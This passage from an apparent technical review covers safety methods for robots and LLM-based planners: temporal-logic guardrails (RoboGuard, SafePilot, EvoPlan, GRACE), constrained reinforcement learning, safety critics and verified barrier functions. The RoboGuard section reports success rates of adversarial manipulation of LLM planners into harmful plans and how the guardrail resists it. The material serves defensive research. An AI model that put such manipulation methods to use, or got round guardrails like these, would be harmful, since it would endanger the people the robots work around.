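Fifteen requirements are too few to rank the models, and newer models may well do better. The mistakes are more informative than the ranking. One requirement, which the researchers had rated hard, was about repeating a failed connection until one of several things happens. The models got it right all 30 times, apparently because its wording follows the structure of the logic. They succeeded in only 17% of attempts on a requirement that allowed a manual override except under two named conditions, where they tended to make the mistake with the implication described above. Another requirement let only the person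 who started a call talk, while everyone else could only listen. The models succeeded in 27% of attempts, and many of their formulas covered the talker or the listeners but not both. Safety rules are often such exceptions and exclusive permissions, so this weakness is a problem for specifying them.

Software can confirm that a formula is grammatical, but a grammatical formula can still misstate the instruction it translates. *VerifyLLM* (Grigorev, Kovalev and Panov, 2025) gives the example "Heat water, add tea, serve", translated as F(heat_water) ∧ F(add_tea) ∧ F(serve). This formula requires each step to happen at some point, in any order, so a robot that serves first and heats the water last satisfies it. To require the order, one could write F(heat_water ∧ F(add_tea ∧ F serve)). The error doesn't break a guarantee in VerifyLLM because the system uses the formula only to give hints to a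 language model, which itself judges whether the plan makes sense.

### Rules that depend on the surroundings

Some rules cannot be translated into fixed logical formulas. "Avoid hazardous areas," for example, requires a list of hazards, and that list can change while the robot is working, as when someone spills water. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) describes RoboGuard, a system that handles such rules by writing its formulas during operation.

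The designer gives RoboGuard general rules and a list of the robot's possible actions. In the experiments, the rules were to respect privacy, harm nobody and avoid hazardous areas. The robot uses its sensors to build a map of the places it can drive to and the objects it can reach from each. A language model then reasons about what each rule in turn means on the current map and writes formulas such as G ¬goto(region_7). RoboGuard joins these with "and" into a single specification, φ_safe. The model that writes φ_safe never receives the user's instructions, which makes it hard for a user to manipulate it into dropping a rule.

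A different language model plans the robot's task. RoboGuard turns the plan into the same symbols and runs it through an automaton built from φ_safe. If the plan passes, it goes ahead unchanged. If it fails, RoboGuard replaces it with one that satisfies φ_safe, while aiming to keep as much of the original plan as safety allows. The planner and the checker share a vocabulary because the formulas can mention only actions and places that exist on the map, though a formula can still name the wrong place.

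Ravichandran and colleagues tested RoboGuard mainly against people trying to make a robot do harm. They used 70 harmful requests in three kinds of simulated environment, for a total of 210 trials for each way of manipulating the planner. With the most effective method of manipulation, the robot carried out the unsafe plan in 92.3% of trials without RoboGuard and 2.3% with it. The rate with RoboGuard rose to 5.2% when the adversary could also study the guardrail's internal workings. The robot still completed all the harmless tasks. In a smaller trial on a physical robot, with 35 harmful requests, RoboGuard stopped every unsafe plan.

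Ravichandran and colleagues also prove that RoboGuard's second stage always returns a plan that is safe according to φ_safe, whatever the planner proposes. The remaining failures therefore came from φ_safe itself, where the language model had missed a constraint or written a wrong one, for instance when it had to recognise that a hammer can be a weapon as well as a tool. In one set of trials, step-by-step reasoning reduced the failure rate from 12.8% to 4.3%. The proof does not cover the quality of φ_safe, for which the evidence is experimental.

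RoboGuard depends on an accurate map as much as on correct reasoning. In one trial, the robot's map initially showed no people, so RoboGuard wrote no constraints about them. When the robot detected a person, RoboGuard added a formula that kept the robot away from them. If the sensors had missed the person, RoboGuard would not have added the formula, and the proof would still have been valid without requiring the robot to keep away.

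### Explaining the fault and asking again

*SafePilot* (Xu, Liu and Kong, 2026) sends a bad plan back to the planner with an explanation, whereas RoboGuard overrides it. The user describes the task in a fixed format and states the constraints in ordinary language. A language model translates the constraints into formulas, and a human expert reviews the formulas and has the model redo any that are wrong. The model then proposes a complete plan. The solver Z3 checks whether each step is possible, for example whether there is a road between two cities, and the temporal-logic library Spot checks the order of the steps. If the plan fails, SafePilot gives the model the step that failed and the constraint it broke, and the model tries again, up to 20 times in the main experiments.

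In one example, a driver starts in city A and has to reach F and G, with the constraint "You should have been to C and D before you go to G". The model's first plan passed through C but not D. SafePilot returned the plan to the model with the violated constraint, and the model's next plan was a valid 11-step route through both C and D.

The formula that the user approved for this constraint was G( ¬g U (c ∧ d) ), where g, c and d mean that the driver has already visited the corresponding city. The word "already" matters because if c and d meant that the driver is now in C and now in D, c ∧ d could never be true and every plan would fail. Somebody would notice that error within minutes, but an error that makes the specification too loose can go unnoticed for years because all the plans pass.

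Xu and colleagues tested SafePilot on 50 block-stacking problems for a robot arm, with 5 to 13 blocks, and 50 navigation problems with 7 to 15 cities. They used two older models, GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-turbo, and compared the full system with versions missing one or more parts. With many blocks, a single attempt almost never produced a valid plan. On the block problems, explaining the fault worked noticeably better than just reporting that the plan was invalid. SafePilot can also split up a goal when the model's confidence in its own answer is low, which helped most on the larger problems. The full system's success rate still fell as the number of blocks grew. Any plan that SafePilot returns satisfies the approved formulas, but it may run out of attempts and return nothing.

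An ordinary search program could find the driver's route without a language model. *EvoPlan* (Nukapotula, Moosavi and colleagues, 2026) compares Fast Downward, a conventional search planner, with its own system, in which a language model proposes and repairs plans and a separate program decides which are valid. When the goal and the action descriptions used the same vocabulary, Fast Downward did at least as well as EvoPlan, at lower cost. When they used different words, such as "hot" and "heated", Fast Downward solved 44% of the household tasks and none of the block-stacking tasks, while EvoPlan solved 98–100%.

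The difference comes from grounding. EvoPlan uses a language model to identify which words correspond, rewrites the goal to match, and then validates the plan. This makes the planner far more useful, but the validator cannot detect a bad match. If the model equated "disinfected" with "wiped", every later check would let a robot into the kitchen after it had only been wiped.

### Checks on measured signals

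A valid sequence of actions can still bring the robot too close to somebody on the way. EvoPlan therefore expands each action into waypoints, the points along the robot's intended path, and checks these against a formula in signal temporal logic. The formula came from recordings of people steering robots along pavements. Two of its 17 clauses are

G( clearance ≥ 0.48 m )

G( crowd ≥ 3 ∨ clearance ≥ 0.6 m )

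Together they require a clearance of 60 centimetres, or 48 if at least three people are nearby. This is a small part of the crowding norm that the hospital could not write down.

When a rule uses measured quantities, a check can return a margin as well as a pass or fail. For the first clause, the margin is the smallest value of clearance − 0.48 along the path. A path with clearances of 0.90, 0.70 and 0.53 metres passes by 5 centimetres, and one whose clearance drops to 0.41 metres fails by 7 centimetres. When a path fails, EvoPlan keeps the part of the plan it has already verified, updates its description of the world and replans from there.

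The formula can also act as a shield for a controller that EvoPlan did not build. The shield predicts the next five steps for each possible action. If the controller's choice would violate the formula while a person or vehicle is close by, the shield replaces it with the action that has the largest margin. In simulated driving, with traffic rules learned in the same way, the shield reduced collisions from 14 to 4. For two controllers moving among simulated people, it removed 82% and 93% of the contacts that stopping would have prevented, and hardly changed how often they reached their goals. The complete planning system ran five missions in a simulated factory with 9 to 15 pedestrians. Four were free of collisions, and in the fifth the crowd left the robot no permitted route in time. On the real robot, a simpler distance monitor triggered the replanning, so those trials provide little evidence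 about the learned formula.

Nukapotula and colleagues state that their guarantees are relative to the learned formula, which covers only norms that its signals can express. But signals do make grounding easier. A distance sensor can be faulty, but engineers know how to calibrate one. No sensor on the hospital robot measures "contaminated", so the software has to infer it from where the robot has been.

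### Rules as moral reasons

Moral rules such as "harm nobody" and "respect privacy" have exceptions that nobody can list in advance. *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues, 2026) presents GRACE, a design that treats these rules as reasons that can outweigh one another. A rule has the form P → φ, meaning that the fact P is a reason for an action of type φ. An action type, such as "protect this information", is more general than a single action, such as dialling a particular number. Some rules take priority over others. GRACE uses deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, to work out what is permissible from the rules that apply.

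Each decision has three stages:

permitted types = Moral Module(observation)

proposed action = Decision Module(permitted types, observation)

executed action = Guard(proposed action, permitted types, observation)

The Moral Module has to reason symbolically, so that people can read and dispute its reasons. The Decision Module can be almost any AI system, including a language model, and picks the permitted course of action that best serves its goal. The Guard blocks any action that is not of a permitted type. A Moral Advisor outside the system, such as a human overseer or a committee, comments on what the system did.

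Jahn and colleagues illustrate the design with an imaginary therapy assistant that starts with two rules: protect sensitive data, and follow the patient's explicit wishes. A patient writes that they are going to a park and will hurt themselves. The park counts as sensitive data because it is the patient's location, so the only permitted type of action is to protect it. The assistant does nothing, and the Guard confirms that this complies.

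As in the linen bag example, the rules omit a case and every check succeeds. GRACE adds a way to correct the omission. The Moral Advisor states what the assistant did, what it should have done (report the danger) and why (the harm was foreseeable). Reporting was not among the permitted types of action, so the system can trace the fault to the Moral Module's rules rather than to the Decision Module or the Guard. It then adds a rule about foreseeable harm and gives it priority over privacy.

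In a second case, the patient also asks the assistant not to intervene. The new rule has no priority over the patient's wishes, so intervening and doing nothing are both permissible, and the Decision Module chooses between them. One round of feedback fixed the case the Advisor had seen, but the corrected rules would still allow the assistant to do nothing in this very similar one.

The example is worked through only on paper, so it shows that the design can incorporate a correction and locate a fault, but doesn't measure how often a real system would get such cases right. It also assumes that software can recognise "sensitive data" and "foreseeable harm" in a patient's message, which is at least as hard as grounding "contaminated". Jahn and colleagues have two proof-of-concept programs and plan to study, among other things, how well the system can incorporate advice from real overseers.

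### When a language model writes the specification

If a language model writes φ, the result seems to depend on a neural network's judgement, which the proof was meant to avoid. At a measured accuracy of 83% per formula, and if errors were independent, the chance of translating ten rules correctly would be 0.83¹⁰, or about 16%.

Formulas still have an advantage over a language model that judges plans one by one, which can make a new mistake on each plan. A formula is short and stays the same, so people can inspect it before the robot moves, but a wrong formula lets the same violation through every time. RoboGuard loses part of this benefit because it writes new formulas whenever the map changes, and nobody can review them all. Its protection depends on how well the language model does in tests, and the proof cannot make it more reliable than that.

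Human review is the most obvious remedy. SafePilot needs it only once for each set of constraints, because it uses the same automaton for every plan. But a reviewer has to know some temporal logic, and the faulty "except" formulas looked plausible at first sight. Newcomb and Ochoa had each model explain its formula in prose, and they also recommend a tool that draws formulas as timelines. An explanation can reveal what the model assumed, but it may be clear even when the model has misread the rule.

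Another option is to let the language model write only the less important rules. In *LogicGuard* (Gokhale, Srivastava and Bullo, 2025), experts write the safety rules, and a language model studies past runs and adds rules against wasted effort, such as crafting a second wooden pickaxe in Minecraft. The system drops a rule that blocks the planner too often. If the rules together leave no possible action, it falls back on a minimal set written by hand. Because of these limits, a bad rule from the model mostly wastes time.

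Writing tests takes less expertise. The benchmark by English and colleagues pairs each formula with one sequence of events that should satisfy it and one that should violate it. A nurse can write such sequences for the hospital without knowing logic. "Pharmacy, isolation ward, kitchen" should fail, so it exposes a formula that lacks the opening G. "Isolation ward, laundry", with the robot staying in the laundry, should pass, which exposes a formula that uses U where it should use W. These tests use room names, so they would miss the norovirus error. To find that error, somebody has to send the robot into the converted ward and check whether its status changes to "contaminated".

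A third safeguard is to have two models translate the same rule independently. A program then searches for a sequence that one formula allows and the other forbids. If no such sequence exists, the formulas mean the same thing. Otherwise, the nurse can look at the rooms in the sequence and decide which formula is right. Comparing the text of the formulas would not be enough, because the same meaning can be written in different ways. This is partly why GPT 5.2, the most accurate model in Newcomb and Ochoa's study, was also the least likely to write the same formula twice. The formulas may also disagree because the rule is ambiguous. *LTLGuard* (2026) lists ambiguous requirements for which a model's formula differed from the expected one.

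Agreement between translators is weaker evidence of a correct translation than it seems, because they can make the same mistakes. If two translators are each wrong 20% of the time and their errors are independent, both are wrong only 4% of the time. But on the "except" requirement, four of the six models failed in all five attempts. Two formulas picked at random from the 30 would both have been wrong 69% of the time, often for the same reason.

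None of these safeguards would reveal the problem with the linen bag, because the gap is in the rule itself. Two faithful translations of the rule would agree with each other, and a reviewer who compared the formula with the rule would approve it. Finding the problem requires asking someone who knows how linen moves around the hospital whether the robot could obey the rule to the letter and still bring an infection into the kitchen.

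## Constraints learned from costs, failures and demonstrations

The hospital has no statement of the crowding norm to translate into a formula, so the robot's operational level has to learn the norm from data. The hospital could assign a penalty to each mishap during training and cap the total. It could train a second network to predict how close the robot will come to a mishap. Or it could record nurses steering the robot and infer what they avoided doing.

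### A budget for collisions

Constrained reinforcement learning keeps a second running total beside the reward. Each step has a cost, for example 1 if the robot bumps into somebody and 0 otherwise, and the designer sets a budget b for the expected total:

maximise E[R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …]

subject to E[C₀ + γC₁ + γ²C₂ + …] ≤ b

The usual training method turns the budget into a price. It multiplies the expected cost by a number λ, the Lagrange multiplier, and subtracts the result from the expected reward. After each round of training it adjusts the price:

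λ ← max(0, λ + α(J − b))

J is the average cost in that round, and α sets how fast the penalty weight changes. The weight rises when J is over budget and falls when it is under.

Suppose the budget is 0.01 collisions per delivery and the robot currently averages 0.05. With α = 100 and λ starting at 0, the first round raises λ to 4. Pushing through a group of people instead of waiting gives the robot 0.1 in extra reward but adds 0.02 expected collisions, which now carry a penalty of 0.08, so pushing through is still worthwhile. A second round at the same collision rate raises λ to 8 and the penalty to 0.16, and the robot learns to wait. If collisions then drop below the budget, λ falls and pushing through can become worthwhile again, so the collision rate may swing above and below the budget before it settles.

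Unlike a fixed penalty, the adaptive penalty keeps rising until the robot meets the collision limit. But the robot only has to meet the limit on average, so at 200 deliveries a day, a limit of 0.01 collisions per delivery allows an average of two collisions a day.

Those collisions may also all involve the same group of people. If the robot meets a visitor on crutches in 4 of the 200 deliveries, and hits two of these visitors but nobody else, it is exactly on budget. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) calls such a limit soft, since some runs may exceed the budget as long as others stay far enough below it. A budget of zero would make the limit hard, because costs can't be negative and any chance of a collision would push the expected total above zero. But training only measures the average over a sample of runs, which can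 be zero by luck.

### SafeVLA: constrained training at scale

A vision-language-action model is a network that takes camera images and an instruction in ordinary language and produces a robot's movements. In *SafeVLA*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied constrained reinforcement learning to a model that had already learned household tasks by imitation. They trained it in simulated homes, drawn from a collection of 150,000, where the robot had to find an object, pick one up, or do both.

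The simulator charged a cost of 1 for each violation, of which there were five kinds:

- getting stuck or colliding in a tight corner
- hitting something the robot had seen earlier but no longer had in view
- damaging fragile things near the target
- knocking down something precariously placed, such as a knife on the edge of a table
- touching dangerous equipment, such as a stove that is switched on

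The budget was 20% of the cost that FLaRe, an existing method that trains for task success alone, had settled at.

| Task | Success, FLaRe | Success, SafeVLA | Violations per run, FLaRe | Violations per run, SafeVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find an object | 82.2% | 86.5% | 12.36 | 1.85 |
| Pick up an object | 91.2% | 92.8% | 7.08 | 0.37 |
| Find it and pick it up | 60.5% | 63.7% | 43.36 | 8.08 |

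Violations fell by between 81% and 95%, and success rose slightly. When Zhang and colleagues instead penalized violations in FLaRe's reward, its success on the combined task dropped to 45%, with 18.19 violations per run. The remaining rate of 1.85 violations per search is still high, since a hospital robot making 200 searches a day would commit about 370 violations.

The choice of training scenes mattered a great deal because the robot learns to avoid only hazards it was penalized for during training. When trained with the same method in simple one-room scenes that lacked the hazards, it committed 5.01 violations per search and succeeded only 64.5% of the time.

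Zhang and colleagues also gave the policy practically impossible tasks. It tended to look around cautiously for a while and then stop, a useful learned behavior that nobody had specified. It averaged 2.20 violations per run, while FLaRe kept bumping into things and averaged 71.68.

Two tests examined whether these results carry over to new conditions. In the first, a language model proposed five further kinds of violation, such as hitting walls and getting stuck in doorways. SafeVLA had 0.53 of these per run and FLaRe 11.14. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the original five costs already covered between 95% and 100% of the incidents. The second test changed the colours, materials and lighting together, and violations per search rose from 1.85, within the task's budget of about 2.3, to 3.21.

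The costs and the multiplier shape the network only during training, so nothing in the finished robot enforces the budget. *VLSA* (2025) criticises the approach for this reason and puts hard limits below the learned policy. *SafeDojo* (2026) keeps the constrained training but uses costs that a video model predicts for future scenes.

### Safety critics and the worst margin ahead

If the cost counts only collisions, a robot travelling at full speed a metre from somebody has a cost of 0 until impact, even if it can no longer stop. A safety critic is a network that can detect this danger earlier by estimating the smallest safety margin the robot will reach.

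Let ℓ(s) be the margin in state s, positive when the robot is safe and negative when it is in violation. For the hospital robot, it could be the distance to the nearest person minus 30 centimetres. The safety value V(s) is the best that any policy can do about the worst margin from s onwards:

V(s) = max over policies of the minimum over time of ℓ(sₜ)

If V(s) is zero or more, some way of driving keeps the robot safe from then on. The states where this holds correspond to the set W used in computing a shield.

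This quantity comes from Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a branch of control theory. *CrossSafe* (2026) gives the equation it satisfies when each action has one definite outcome s′:

V(s) = min{ ℓ(s), maxₐ V(s′) }

The worst margin from here on is either the present one or the worst one after the best next action, whichever is smaller.

Suppose a porter's trolley blocks the corridor and the robot is one metre from the porter at full speed. If it brakes as hard as it can, it will be 0.5 metres away after one step and will stop 0.2 metres away after two. The margins in these three states are 0.7, 0.2 and −0.1 metres. Computed backwards from the last state, V is −0.1 there, min(0.2, −0.1) = −0.1 in the middle state, and min(0.7, −0.1) = −0.1 in the first. V is negative in the first state, even though the margin there is 0.7 metres, because the robot can no longer avoid the violation.

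Exact solutions become impractical beyond small problems, because the computation grows so fast with the number of quantities in the state. Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging hamilton-jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*, showed how to learn the value by trial and error, and tested this on simulated systems with up to 18 state dimensions. A common form of their update is

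Q(s, a) ← (1 − γ) ℓ(s) + γ min{ ℓ(s), E[max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)] }

Q(s, a) is the critic's estimate of the lowest margin ahead if the robot takes action a now and drives as safely as possible afterwards. The inner maximum picks the safest next action a′. Because of the minimum, a violation also lowers the estimates for the states that lead to it. E averages over the possible next states.

The discount factor γ makes learning converge. Each update shrinks the gap between any two estimates to at most γ times its previous size, so repeated updates lead to a single answer. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *λ-Reachability*, interpret γ as the probability that the run continues. With probability 1 − γ, the run ends immediately and only the current margin counts.

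Discounting can change the sign of the value, though. With γ = 0.9, the values in the porter example are −0.1, then 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × (−0.1) = −0.07, and finally 0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × (−0.07) = +0.007. The critic would rate the robot as barely safe even though it is bound to get too close. With γ = 0.99, the last value is −0.089, which has the right sign. Designers therefore usually raise γ towards 1 during training. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) argues that some discounted versions achieve convergence by changing what the value means, and proposes one that leaves the boundary of the safe set unchanged.

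A less obvious problem is that averaging over chance events can lead a critic to accept rare collisions, much as a collision budget does. Suppose there is a 1% chance that somebody steps out of a doorway into the robot, giving a margin of −0.3, and that the margin is otherwise 0.7. The average is 0.69, so the critic rates the action as safe. The shield computation would block it, because it requires every possible outcome to be safe.

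Learning adds errors of its own. Each update relies on the critic's current estimate for the next state, so early mistakes spread, and news of a collision 20 steps ahead needs about 20 updates to travel back. Chen and colleagues instead use the worst margin over a random number of recorded steps, which gave more accurate safety estimates on simulated and real humanoid robots. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey, also points to the large number of samples that critics need and to networks forgetting what they learned earlier. (A barrier function also marks out a set of safe states, and engineers can learn one from data too.)

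### ShieldVLA: a critic that directs the training

A critic needs a margin for every moment, but a camera image doesn't provide one. *ShieldVLA* (Tayal and Nambi, 2026) obtains it from a vision-language model, a network that answers questions about pictures. For a wheeled robot, the model rates each frame on five questions: how close the nearest obstacle is, whether the robot is heading towards it, whether they are touching, how much of the obstacle is hidden, and how much room there is to manoeuvre. A weighted sum of the ratings gives a danger score. The system then calibrates this score using a single label for each run, which records whether anything unsafe happened, and uses the result as the margin ℓ.

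The critic learns from these margins while the robot practises, and its estimate decides what the policy learns from each situation:

if Q(s, a) > δ, train the policy on the task reward alone

otherwise, train the policy only to raise Q(s, a)

Here a is the action the policy would take, and δ is a small buffer against errors. In constrained reinforcement learning, the penalty on risk, weighted by λ, applies everywhere, even in an empty corridor. ShieldVLA instead applies the task reward only where the critic rates the robot as safe, and the safety penalty only where it doesn't. After training, the robot runs only the policy, without a shield, the critic or the vision-language model.

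Tayal and Nambi compared the method with SafeVLA on five simulated tasks. They counted a run as a success only if the robot reached its goal without any violations.

| Task | Success, SafeVLA | Success, ShieldVLA | Cost per run, SafeVLA | Cost per run, ShieldVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car among obstacles | 22% | 32% | 2.66 | 1.30 |
| Wheeled robot in a room | 34% | 54% | 14.6 | 6.9 |
| Household navigation | 59% | 68% | 1.82 | 1.44 |
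| Household fetching | 34% | 49% | 8.98 | 5.50 |
| Robot arm reaching past a cylinder | 34% | 45% | 13.4 | 3.5 |

ShieldVLA did better on every task, but even at its best, about a third of runs failed or involved a violation. The gate seems to account for much of the improvement. When the same critic only added a penalty to the reward, the wheeled robot's success rate fell from 54% to 33%, and the cost rose from 6.9 to 7.8.

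The danger scores are the weaker part. On a set of difficult frames from before any contact, the scorer ranked a dangerous frame above a safe one 51% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Adding two questions proposed by a larger model raised this to 61%. A smaller scorer reached only 50% to 55%, yet the wheeled robot trained with it did nearly as well, with 56% success and a cost of 7.59. So it isn't clear how much the robot learned from early warnings rather than from scores for danger that was already obvious.

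Tayal and Nambi also replaced the graded scores with a binary collision signal. The wheeled robot's cost fell from 6.9 to 2.8 and the arm's from 3.5 to 1.2, but their success rates dropped to 31% and 25%. With the graded scores, the robots entered places they avoided under the binary signal, so they finished more tasks but also committed more violations.

Tayal and Nambi call their safety claims "empirical rather than formal". The proof that the update converges doesn't cover a neural network trained on finite data, and the critic can learn the boundary of the safe set only in regions the policy visits. If unsafe events are very rare in training, somebody has to tune δ by hand. All five tasks were simulations.

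### Inferring a limit from what people avoid

Counting collisions doesn't capture the crowding norm, but the hospital can record nurses steering the robot by remote control. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning uses such demonstrations to infer the limits the nurses followed.

The algorithm infers constraints from opportunities that demonstrators pass up. Suppose that in 400 recorded encounters, the nurses drove past people when the gap was at least 60 centimetres and otherwise waited, although squeezing past would have saved about five seconds each time. If the nurses wanted to deliver quickly, they must have had another reason to wait, so the algorithm infers that squeezing past is prohibited.

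Yue, Li and Liu (2024), in *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, make this precise. Let A(s, a) be the extra reward that action a would have brought in state s, compared with what the demonstrators did. For a hard limit, the inferred cost c(s, a) follows from three cases:

| What the demonstrations contain | Inferred cost | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrators took a | c = 0, allowed | Passing with a gap of 70 cm |
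| They never took a, and A(s, a) > 0 | c > 0, forbidden | Passing with a gap of 40 cm |
| They never took a, and A(s, a) ≤ 0 | c = 0, for lack of evidence | Turning back and taking a longer corridor |

The nurses might have been under strict orders to stay out of the longer corridor, perhaps because it runs past rooms where patients are asleep. The recordings would look the same without such orders, because the nurses had no reason to go there. The method searches for the smallest set of prohibitions that explains the demonstrations, so it treats the corridor as allowed.

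The algorithm alternates between two steps. It uses constrained reinforcement learning to train a policy under the limits found so far, then compares the policy's runs with the demonstrations and raises the cost wherever the robot goes and the nurses don't. In the first round there are no limits, and the robot squeezes past everybody, so the algorithm raises the cost of narrow gaps. In the second round, the robot learns to save time by cutting through a row of chairs where visitors are waiting. No nurse did that in the demonstrations, so the algorithm raises the cost of this too. The rounds continue until the robot drives much as the nurses do.

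Constraints learned from demonstrations can capture more than written rules would. Liu and colleagues give the example of cars merging on a motorway, where the right distance is short in slow, dense traffic and long in bad weather at high speed. A written rule would have to specify a distance for every combination of speed, traffic and weather, whereas drivers demonstrate these distances without having to state them.

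But several limits can fit the same recordings. If the nurses always drove at one metre per second, their behaviour fits both "keep 60 centimetres away" and "leave a gap of at least 0.6 seconds' travel at the current speed". The first rule requires 60 centimetres at any speed, while the second requires 30 at half a metre per second and 90 at one and a half. More recordings at the same speed won't show which rule the nurses followed. The hospital needs recordings at different speeds, and it has to know to vary the speed. Yue and colleagues accept that the exact limit is generally impossible to identify and have their algorithms recover the whole set of costs that fit.

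The reward is uncertain as well. The nurses may have had no limit in mind and been in no hurry. An algorithm that assumes they valued every second will wrongly infer a limit from their patience and produce a robot that waits too often. Liu and colleagues explain that most methods assume the reward is known, because otherwise many combinations of reward and limit explain the same behaviour equally well.

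Careless demonstrations cause the opposite error. If a nurse late for a break once squeezed past somebody with 30 centimetres to spare, this counts as allowed under the first row of the table. Many algorithms therefore assume that demonstrators usually, but not always, choose the best permitted action. They then give little weight to a single lapse, but also to a single deliberate exception, such as squeezing past somebody to reach an emergency.

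### A patient on the floor

A patient collapses in the corridor between the general ward and the pharmacy. The robot should stop well short of the patient and call for help, but it has never encountered a person lying down, either in simulation or in the recordings.

A policy trained on a collision budget has learned to avoid contact. It may well steer around a patient lying in its way as it would around a bag of linen, passing ten centimetres from their head without registering a collision. Adding such cases to the simulator at realistic rates would hardly help. If a patient lies in the robot's way once in 10,000 deliveries, or once every 50 days, and the robot hits every one, the average rises by 0.0001 collisions per delivery, which is 1% of the budget.

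ShieldVLA's scorer has a better chance with a fallen patient, since a large vision-language model has probably learned from many pictures of people lying on floors. But it rates only the frames that come up in training and is no longer on the robot when the patient falls. The questions for the wheeled robot also concern how close the obstacle is and how much room there is, not what the obstacle is.

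The limit inferred from the nurses' demonstrations does not help either, because it would let the robot drive past the patient with a gap of 60 centimetres. Any nurse would have stopped, but none of them faced this situation during the demonstrations, and the method infers limits only for situations in which the demonstrators' behaviour is known.

No experiment described here tested this exact case, but related ones give little reason for confidence. *Benchmarking Obstacle-Conditioned Safety in Household Robot Navigation* (2026) found that current vision-language policies do not consistently adapt their motion to the kind of obstacle. In *LIBERO-Safety*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained robot-arm policies by plain imitation on 19,664 collision-free demonstrations. They then took the policy with the best overall results and tested how well it reached around hands that held unfamiliar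 objects in unfamiliar ways. Training it on ten times as many demonstrations per task reduced collisions only from 12.7% of runs to 10.0%. In another group of tasks, rearranging the objects on the table raised collisions from 2.7% to 6.3%, while the success rate barely changed.

The hospital might therefore not notice the problem in its delivery statistics. *ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026) describes a run in which a robot arm successfully lifted a pot after moving through a dangerously hot zone. The hospital robot could likewise deliver its medicine on time and log a success even though it had left the patient on the floor.

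A learned predictor that stays on during operation can catch some of what training missed. Zhong, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots*, use one to rank possible actions before the robot moves. In simulation, their system reduced the share of collisions that went unpredicted from 21% to 14%. They rely on fixed limits that the predictor cannot override, rather than the predictor itself, for any guarantee.

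### What a clean record can establish

Suppose the hospital tests the robot on 200 deliveries and it doesn't touch anybody. If the true collision rate were 1.5% per delivery, the chance of this result would be 0.985²⁰⁰, or about 5%. So the test gives reasonable grounds for believing that the rate is below 1.5%, but at 200 deliveries a day, a rate of 1.5% would mean three collisions a day on average.

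To show with the same confidence that the robot causes less than one collision a year, the hospital would need about 219,000 collision-free deliveries, which would take three years. A simulator could run that many much faster, but the result would hold only for simulated people. The calculation also assumes that future deliveries resemble the recorded ones and that the policy stays the same, so a software update would restart the count. If nobody collapsed in a corridor during those three years, the record would contain no evidence of how the robot responds when someone does.

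## Learned safety functions that can be verified

A learned limit can be backed by a proof, which is stronger support than a clean test record. A solver can check a safety function without knowing how a network arrived at it, because the proof is about the finished function. Similarly, anyone can check that 83 × 97 = 8,051 without knowing how somebody found the factors. The function only has to come with conditions that a program can check in every state of a model.

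### Barrier functions

The usual choice is a barrier function, h. Like a safety critic, it gives each state a number, and the states where h is zero or more form a set that the robot should never leave. Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, require two things of it:

1. h is negative in every unsafe state.
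2. Wherever h ≥ 0, some available action keeps dh/dt ≥ −αh.

Here dh/dt is the rate at which h changes, and α is a positive constant. At the edge of the set, h is 0, so the second condition requires an action that doesn't lower h. Deeper inside, h may fall, but the maximum allowed rate shrinks as h approaches 0. A robot that starts inside the set and always takes such an action never leaves it, and the first condition ensures that the whole set is safe. The set serves the same purpose as W in the shield computation, but nobody has to list its states.

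Suppose the hospital decides that the robot must stay at least half a metre away from people. The robot is driving straight towards somebody who is standing still, d is the distance between them in metres, and the robot can change its speed instantly. Take h = d − 0.5 and α = 1. If the robot approaches at speed v, then dh/dt = −v, and the second condition becomes

v ≤ d − 0.5

The robot may approach at up to 1.0 m/s when it is 1.5 metres away, but only at 0.2 m/s when it is 0.7 metres away. If it starts at 1.5 metres and always drives at the limit, it is 0.87 metres away after one second, 0.64 after two and 0.55 after three, and it never reaches 0.5. A small program can enforce this limit by reducing the learned policy's chosen speed when it is too high, and some designs put such a filter beneath a robot foundation model.

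Suppose a network has learned h = d − 0.2 instead. This function allows 0.5 m/s at 0.7 metres and lets the robot come as close as 0.2 metres to the person. The second condition still holds, because the robot can always slow down enough, but the first fails. At 0.3 metres, h is 0.1, although the hospital counts that distance as unsafe. This one state refutes the function, but a test drive might never produce it. If the hospital had chosen a minimum of 0.2 metres, the function would have passed.

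The correct-looking function d − 0.5 can fail too, once the model becomes more realistic. Suppose the robot can brake at no more than 1 m/s². Its speed is now part of the state, and its action is how hard to brake. At 0.7 metres and 1 m/s, h is falling at 1 per second, while the condition allows only 0.2, and no amount of braking changes the speed at that instant. The remedy is to subtract the braking distance:

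h = d − 0.5 − v²/2

Under full braking, the braking distance shrinks at the same rate as the gap, so h stays constant and the second condition holds. A robot travelling at 1 m/s now has to start braking when the gap is 1.0 metre.

This formula takes two lines of school physics to derive. Finding h by hand is much harder for a robot that turns, slips and carries a shifting load, so engineers use a neural network instead.

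### Training against counterexamples

Ordinary training checks the conditions only on sampled states. A network can satisfy both conditions on a million samples and violate them between those samples, so the next step is to give the network and the model to a verifier, a program that searches for any state where a condition fails.

Suppose the network assigns h = 0.05 to a state in which a robot is 0.8 metres from a person and moving towards them at 0.9 m/s. Even with full braking, the robot would stop only 0.4 metres from the person. The verifier finds that h falls too fast in this state whatever the robot does, and returns the state as a counterexample. The training program adds it to the data, trains the network further and submits the new version to the verifier. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu, 2025) describes this as a loop between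 a learner and a verifier, which continues until the verifier finds no counterexample or time runs out.

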